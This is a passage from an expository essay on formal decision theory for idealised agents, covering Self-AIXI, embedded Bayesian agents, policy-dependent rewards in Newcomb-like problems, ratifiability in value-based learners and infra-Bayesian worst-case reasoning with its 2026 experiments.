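But suppose a corridor gives a reward of 0.6, and a room next to it has two buttons, one giving 1 and the other nothing. An agent that expects to press a button at random values the room at 0.5 and stays in the corridor, so it may never learn that it would have pressed the right button. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but only under assumptions that exclude such cases. One is that the agent's predicted behaviour after an unusual action must not fall much further short of the best possible than its predicted behaviour after a usual one. According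 to Meulemans and colleagues, this condition fails for mixtures based on Solomonoff's prior. Another assumption is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The 2023 paper did not show how to ensure this, but later work has done so using reflective oracles.

In a single Newcomb game, Self-AIXI makes the same choice as AIXI, unless one-boxing and two-boxing have exactly the same expected reward. It has no later actions to predict, so the expected reward of each choice depends only on $\xi$. Self-AIXI may be quite sure that it will take both boxes, but it draws no conclusion from this about what is in the opaque one, because it updates its beliefs about environments only on percepts and its beliefs about policies only on actions.

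### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with evidential reasoning. Their embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses called "universes", each of which describes the agent's behaviour and everything else. As in joint AIXI, the agent updates the weights of its hypotheses using its own actions as well as its percepts. It then chooses by action-evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to causal decision theory because it offers new routes to cooperation and because it fits present-day prediction models, which estimate what tends to follow an action but do not easily represent an intervention.

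The embedded agent chooses differently from a decoupled agent only if its beliefs about itself are connected to its beliefs about its environment. If the initial weight of every universe is the weight of its policy multiplied by the weight of its environment, the two agents behave exactly alike. The connection matters when, for example, the environment may contain a copy of the agent.

Meulemans and colleagues show how such agents can come to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents care only about the current round, so fear of retaliation plays no part. Each gives a probability of $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is its exact copy, and $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same collection. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from this collection defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if its opponent does too.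 After $k$ rounds in which both have defected, the copy hypothesis has the probability

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

If the opponent is not a copy, let $c$ be the probability that it cooperates next. The expected points are

$$E(\text{cooperating}) = 2\beta + 2(1-\beta)\,c$$

$$E(\text{defecting}) = 1 + 2(1-\beta)\,c$$

so the agent cooperates when $\beta$ is greater than 1/2. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that $m_k$ halves in each of the first few rounds. Then $\beta$ rises from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64. Both agents defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. Defecting together helped to convince them that they were copies, because two unrelated policies would probably have diverged by then.

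However, rounds of mutual defection are not evidence against the hypothesis that the opponent always defects. If policies that always defect make up a fifth of the collection, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2 and $\beta$ never rises above 0.36, so the agents defect forever even though they are copies.

The same calculation works for Newcomb's problem. Let $\beta$ now be the probability that the forecast matches the agent's choice because the predictor has run a copy of the agent, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to the choice. One-boxing raises the probability of a full box by $\beta$, so the agent one-boxes if $\beta$ is greater than 0.001. AIXI applies the same threshold to action-determined programs. Unlike AIXI, the embedded agent does not have to believe anything false about causes to one-box.

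A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions may also find the necessary hypothesis simpler, because a universe with two copies of one agent needs only one description of that agent. A prior that favours short descriptions will therefore favour this universe over one with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues report a proof that under a universal prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, and they add that this reasoning supports a large $\alpha$. But that information may not be enough for cooperation, and an opponent that always defects is also very simple to describe. Whether a universal prior makes copies cooperate therefore depends on comparing program lengths, as AIXI's choice between the boxes does.

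Embedded agents are still Bayes-optimal in a sense, because no policy has a higher expected reward according to the agent's own predictions of what follows each action. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an ordinary decoupled agent could behave identically if it were certain of a single environment that matched those predictions. An AIXI that two-boxes and an embedded agent that one-boxes can therefore both be optimal according to their own beliefs.

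### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* to describe how embedded agents behave in the long run. In this equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs when it treats its actions as evidence, and those beliefs give the right probabilities for everything that actually happens. Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies if each believes that the other will cooperate exactly when it does. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by defecting if the other's move stayed the same.

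Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in repeated games come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and they never rule out any action. The researchers meet the first condition with a universal prior by using either reflective oracles or their own alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own class can query.

The twins that defect forever are also in a subjective embedded equilibrium, so Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which everyone knows the other policies and agrees on how the agents' choices are connected. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if the twins agree that their moves always match. Agents in repeated games approach an embedded equilibrium if they share a mixture of universes.

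Outside repeated games, subjective embedded equilibrium excludes almost nothing. In any environment, any deterministic policies form such an equilibrium under some set of beliefs. As with the dogmatic priors, this is because an agent that never deviates from its policy never discovers that it was wrong about what would have happened if it had deviated.

An embedded agent can be trapped in this way in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it gives nearly all its weight to a universe in which it two-boxes and the opaque box is empty, and the rest to one in which it acts at random and the opaque box is also empty. Only the second universe allows one-boxing, so the agent expects to get nothing if it one-boxes. It therefore takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and finds the opaque box empty. Its beliefs were right about everything that happened. Treating its action as evidence did not help, because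 the opaque box was also empty in the only universe where it might have one-boxed.

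## Defining optimality when rewards depend on the policy

An embedded agent that one-boxes and one that two-boxes can each be optimal by its own beliefs. To say which has the better policy, we need a standard that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. If there is a predictor, the standard must also let the forecast change with the policy.

### Letting the predictor respond to each policy

Suppose again that the predictor fills the opaque box with the probability $p$ that the agent's policy one-boxes, but let $q$ be the probability with which the agent actually one-boxes when it reaches the boxes. Its expected reward is

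$$U(q, p) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-q).$$

The most direct definition of optimality assumes that the agent carries out the policy the predictor examined, so that $q = p$. The best policy is then the one with the highest $U(p,p)$, which rises from 1,000 dollars at $p = 0$ to 1,000,000 at $p = 1$, so always one-boxing is optimal. Bell and colleagues use this definition. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb applies it to two versions of the problem with transparent boxes.

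In the full-box version, already described, the million depends on what the agent would do on seeing it. In the empty-box version, the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if she expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Reward in the full-box version | Reward in the empty-box version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
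| One-boxing | Two-boxing | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-boxing | One-boxing | 0 | 1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing | Two-boxing | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the full-box version, the best policies one-box on seeing the million, although CDT and EDT both recommend two-boxing at that point. In the empty-box version, the best policy two-boxes on seeing the million. Under the direct definition, the optimal policy is therefore whichever one receives the most reward with the given predictor, whether or not it one-boxes.

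Sometimes there is no best policy. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent is more likely to one-box than to two-box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.51 expects 1,000,490 dollars, and at 0.501 it expects 1,000,499. The expected payoff approaches 1,000,500 as the probability falls towards 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the box is empty. Bell and colleagues mostly avoid such cases by assuming that rewards change continuously with the policy. They consider this realistic because a predictor that cannot calculate a program's exact probabilities can still estimate them by sampling its behaviour.

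A defender of CDT can accept these calculations and still deny that they measure rational choice. As with the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent can affect only $q$ when it chooses, and lowering $q$ always increases its payoff. The direct definition identifies which policy it would have been good to have when the predictor made its prediction, but the defender is asking which choice is rational afterward.

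The two questions come further apart in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, she gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the direct definition selects paying. But when the predictor asks for the money, the agent knows that the coin has landed heads and that paying will bring it nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Someone who agrees with Parfit that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts will say that paying is one of them.

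### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues ask what ordinary learning programs would do in such worlds. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend on the agent's policy. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rules for the next state and the reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

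The learners they study are value-based, meaning they keep an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each state. The learners usually take the action with the highest estimate but sometimes try another. The best-known kind, ε-greedy, tries another with a small probability $\varepsilon$.

In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 units and the opaque box contains either 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. One-boxing then yields $10p$ on average and two-boxing yields $10p + 5$, while the policy's expected reward, averaged over both choices, is $5 + 5p$.

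| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Value of the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an ε-greedy learner starts out one-boxing 90 per cent of the time. The few times it two-boxes, it gets 14 on average instead of 9, so it comes to prefer two-boxing. Once it two-boxes 90 per cent of the time, the predictor usually leaves the box empty, and the learner's average reward falls from 9.5 to 5.5. It doesn't switch back, because two-boxing still brings 5 more than one-boxing. If it gradually stops experimenting, its average reward approaches 5, half of the 10 it would get by always one-boxing.

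A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it might take is among the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box. Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners whose estimates become accurate and who eventually take only the actions they consider best. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. If some other action were better under the policy, the learner would eventually estimate its value as higher and move away from the policy.

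The proof needs accurate estimates even for actions that the learner has almost stopped taking. If the estimates are accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, its final policy need only be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions it takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable, including always one-boxing. A learner that started with a low estimate of two-boxing and never tried it could therefore one-box forever, and would earn more than one that experimented.

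In another of the paper's examples, the best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. An agent takes the first of two actions with probability $p$, and the expected rewards are

$$R_1 = 1 - 100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad R_2 = -100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first action's reward is always higher by 1, but both rewards fall steeply as the policy moves away from an even mixture. A policy that takes the first action with probability $p$ has value $p - 100(p - 1/2)^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.5025 at $p = 0.505$. A learner cannot settle there because it would learn that the first action gives a higher reward. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and has value −24. The only other weakly ratifiable policy always takes the second action and has value −25.

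A strongly ratifiable policy exists in every continuous Newcomblike decision process, but a learner may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, the only such policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner always gives one city a higher probability, so it cannot settle on an even mixture and never settles at all. Softmax learners can do better because they choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and they favour the highest-valued action more strongly over time. In a variant where dying in Aleppo still brings some reward, the best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time and is also ratifiable. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if they shifted towards the highest-valued action slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a game with three actions in which such learners move away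 from the only strongly ratifiable policy whenever they come near it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable. The requirement suits CDT because it holds the forecast fixed while comparing actions, whereas the direct definition lets the forecast change with the policy. Neither the theorem nor the simulations can settle which comparison is right, but they show that a program that learns the value of actions one at a time will tend to compare them with the forecast held fixed, even if nobody has programmed it to follow CDT.

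A learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners come to choose the policy with the highest expected reward in EDT's sense. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing. They think this approach could avoid the difficulty in principle but do not know how practical it would be.

### Assuming the worst about what cannot be known

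Infra-Bayesianism changes the agent's beliefs as well as its standard of success. Its main developers, Vanessa Kosoy and a researcher who writes as Diffractor, present it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) as a solution to the problem of an agent whose hypotheses do not include the truth. AIXI can have this problem when the world contains a predictor that uses AIXI's own policy.

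A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible event, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of these probabilities unspecified, so it corresponds to a set of probability distributions. The agent values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value.

For example, suppose an agent knows only that one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. A Bayesian agent would need a prior over these ranges, and its choice might depend on that prior. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and plays the second machine.

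This caution gives an agent a guarantee, as one of the developers explains in a comment on *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a post in the 2020 sequence. Each hypothesis describes a property that the world may have. If the agent can learn a class of hypotheses and cares enough about the distant future, it will do at least as well as someone could guarantee if they knew which of these properties the world has. It doesn't need to know anything else about the world.

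### How a worst-case agent represents a predictor

We can apply the basic idea to Newcomb's problem by considering two worlds, one where the predictor has forecast one-boxing and one where she has forecast two-boxing. If the agent simply assumed it was in the worse world, it would expect nothing from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so it would take both boxes.

The 2020 post avoids this with the Nirvana trick. Each world has a forecast of the agent's actions written into it, and an agent that contradicts the forecast receives an infinite reward.

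| What the agent does | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | Infinite | 1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Infinite | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent looks only at the worst case, so it ignores the worlds in which the predictor is wrong and the reward is infinite. It therefore one-boxes. The infinite reward is there only to stop wrong forecasts from affecting the agent's choice, and the agent doesn't expect to receive it.

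Gelb's more recent version treats a wrong forecast as a logical contradiction. The agent minimises its greatest expected loss, and a contradictory course of events can never be the worst case because it adds no loss. Some of AIXI's programs similarly stop producing output if AIXI's action contradicts their forecast, but how much they affect its choice depends on their weight. The infra-Bayesian agent instead treats the predictor's accuracy as part of a single hypothesis.

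Gelb points out that when the box is opaque, this hypothesis is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. This is the action-determined translation, so AIXI would make the same choice if it were certain of that environment. In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader asks whether the method is just EDT that assigns zero probability to wrong forecasts, and the reply is that in Newcomb's problem it is.

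In counterfactual mugging, a Bayesian agent that sees heads drops the worlds in which the coin landed tails, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of what it would have earned in them. In the world where the predictor expects it to pay, the tails branch contributes $0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 5{,}000$ dollars, and paying on heads brings the total to $5{,}000 - 50 = 4{,}950$. In the world where the predictor expects it to refuse, the tails branch contributes nothing, and refusing leaves the total at zero. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to do before the toss.

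The infra-Bayesian agent also does better than EDT in a variant of the problem with the honest researcher and the trading program. In this variant, a blackmailer asks for 1,000 dollars and the possible disaster is a termite infestation. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, while EDT again recommends paying, which costs 990 dollars more on average.

### A predictor whose mistakes would never show

The method fails in the full-box version with transparent boxes. Suppose the agent's policy is to one-box if it sees the million and to two-box if it sees an empty box. The direct definition gives this policy a value of a million dollars. But the infra-Bayesian agent also has to consider a world in which the predictor wrongly expects it to two-box on seeing the million, and so leaves the box empty. The agent never gets the chance to prove that forecast wrong, so this world, where it earns 1,000 dollars,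 counts as a possible worst case.

An agent that would two-box on seeing the million has the same worst case. The two policies are therefore equally good by the infra-Bayesian standard, although one earns a thousand times as much as the other when the predictor is accurate.

Gelb calls the missing condition *pseudocausality*. Roughly, it requires that a policy do as well as the best one if the two differ only in situations that never arise under the first. The full-box version violates this condition, because an agent that would two-box on seeing the million never sees it. Gelb states a theorem for agents that repeatedly face a problem satisfying the condition. As such an agent gives more weight to later rounds, the loss it can guarantee approaches the lowest loss under the direct definition. In this limit, policies that are optimal by the infra-Bayesian standard are also optimal by the direct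 definition.

If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the problem disappears in the long run. Suppose she fills the box 1 per cent of the time for agents that she expects to two-box on seeing the million. An agent that would in fact one-box then occasionally gets a chance to prove her wrong. The probability that it gets no such chance in 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. With enough rounds, the agent therefore prefers to one-box when it sees the million.

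The 2020 post instead suggests allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. A contradiction could then count even if the agent would never be in a position to bring it about. This allows the theory to represent more problems with predictors, but the post concedes that the mathematics is cleaner and fits better with learning theory if rewards stay finite.

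### Learning with incomplete hypotheses

These results describe the best policy for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. If the agent has to find that hypothesis, it needs a further guarantee. Researchers have proved some guarantees of this kind for bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same set of options. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a version in which each hypothesis gives a set of distributions for every option. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution that the true hypothesis allows.

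The learner's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the most that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee per round. For a large class of these problems, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows only as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. If its regret were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, it would fall short by 0.1 per round over 100 rounds and by 0.01 per round over 10,000.

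*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a special case where a program can achieve nearly the same rate in a reasonable amount of time. The options and outcomes form balls in ordinary space, and linear equations connect each option to its possible average outcomes. No learner can improve on the $\sqrt{T}$ rate in this case, apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for them.

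The value of such a guarantee depends on the hypothesis it refers to. Suppose a learner never randomises and plays many Newcomb games against a perfect predictor. The hypothesis that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000 is then true in every round. Each round of two-boxing adds $999,000 to the learner's regret, so if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, it must two-box less and less often. Gelb draws the same conclusion for any infra-Bayesian learner that has the right hypothesis and achieves low regret.

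If the learner randomises and the predictor knows only its probabilities, the opaque box will sometimes be empty when the learner one-boxes, so the hypothesis that the box is full whenever the learner one-boxes is false. If the only true hypothesis left is that the box may contain anything, $V^*$ is 1,000 dollars, and a learner can meet the guarantee by always taking both boxes.

### The 2026 experiments

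In May 2026, a group of mostly student researchers published what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. Their paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, compares it with Bayesian agents in several simple games. When the infra-Bayesian agent had a single ordinary prior and no open probabilities, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as it should.

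For Newcomb's problem, they put 1 dollar in the transparent box and 10 dollars in the opaque one if the predictor forecast one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ forecasts one-boxing with probability

$$f = (2\alpha - 1)\,p + (1 - \alpha)$$

for an agent that one-boxes with probability $p$. The value of the policy is therefore $10f + (1 - p)$. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 dollars on average and two-boxing 2. The two are equal at an accuracy of 0.55, where both earn 5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it, so it always got the highest reward available.

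The result is weaker evidence for infra-Bayesianism than it may seem. The researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. It tried a list of policies in this model and picked the best. Any agent that did the same would have got the same score without assuming the worst. The paper claims that the agent outperforms CDT and EDT, but it compares them only in words, and it grants that EDT also one-boxes. The objection to EDT is that it gets the right answer for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems.

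The worst-case rule matters more in a game with no predictor. One of the game's two slot machines pays out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In risky worlds, the player also sometimes loses 1,000 units on the better machine. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability open. The table gives each agent's median regret compared with a player who knew everything about the world, and its rate of catastrophic losses.

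| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the disaster that befalls a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds are safe, its caution makes its median regret about 100 times that of a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

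The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. Their program handles only games with finitely many outcomes, few hypotheses and no changing states, so it cannot yet plan over several steps. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, much faster than the rate in Kosoy's theorem.

### Is there a counterpart of AIXI's theorem?

One could imitate AIXI's definition directly. Give each policy-dependent environment $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$, let $V_\nu(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ when any predictor in $\nu$ responds to $\pi$ itself, and call a policy optimal if it maximises

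$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu(\pi).$$

If there are finitely many policies, at least one must be optimal. By definition, no other policy has a higher average reward, just as no other agent has a higher average than AIXI. If the average gives enough weight to accurate predictors, the optimal policy would one-box.

Unlike AIXI's policy, such a policy would not remain the best one after every history, given what the agent has learned by then. In counterfactual mugging, the policy with the highest value at the start can require the agent to give up 100 dollars for nothing later on. Bell and colleagues note that the usual equation for finding a best policy one action at a time fails even in Newcomb's problem. We would have to compare whole policies instead. With two actions, two possible observations and only five steps, there are $2^{31}$ of them, or about two billion.

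The prior would also be hard to construct. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, and a similarly general prior would have to cover predictors that can model the agent using it. Reflective oracles make this possible for some agents, but Kosoy and Pathak consider it an open problem to find a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner.

Bell and colleagues' theorem limits which policies learners can converge to, but does not guarantee that those policies earn much reward. The infra-Bayesian theorems do guarantee a certain level of reward. In one respect they are stronger than AIXI's, since a learner with low regret has a guarantee for each hypothesis in its class and not only for the average. But the class must be small enough to learn, which rules out the class of all computable environments because some of them contain inescapable traps. The learner is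 also not guaranteed the highest average reward, only what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case.
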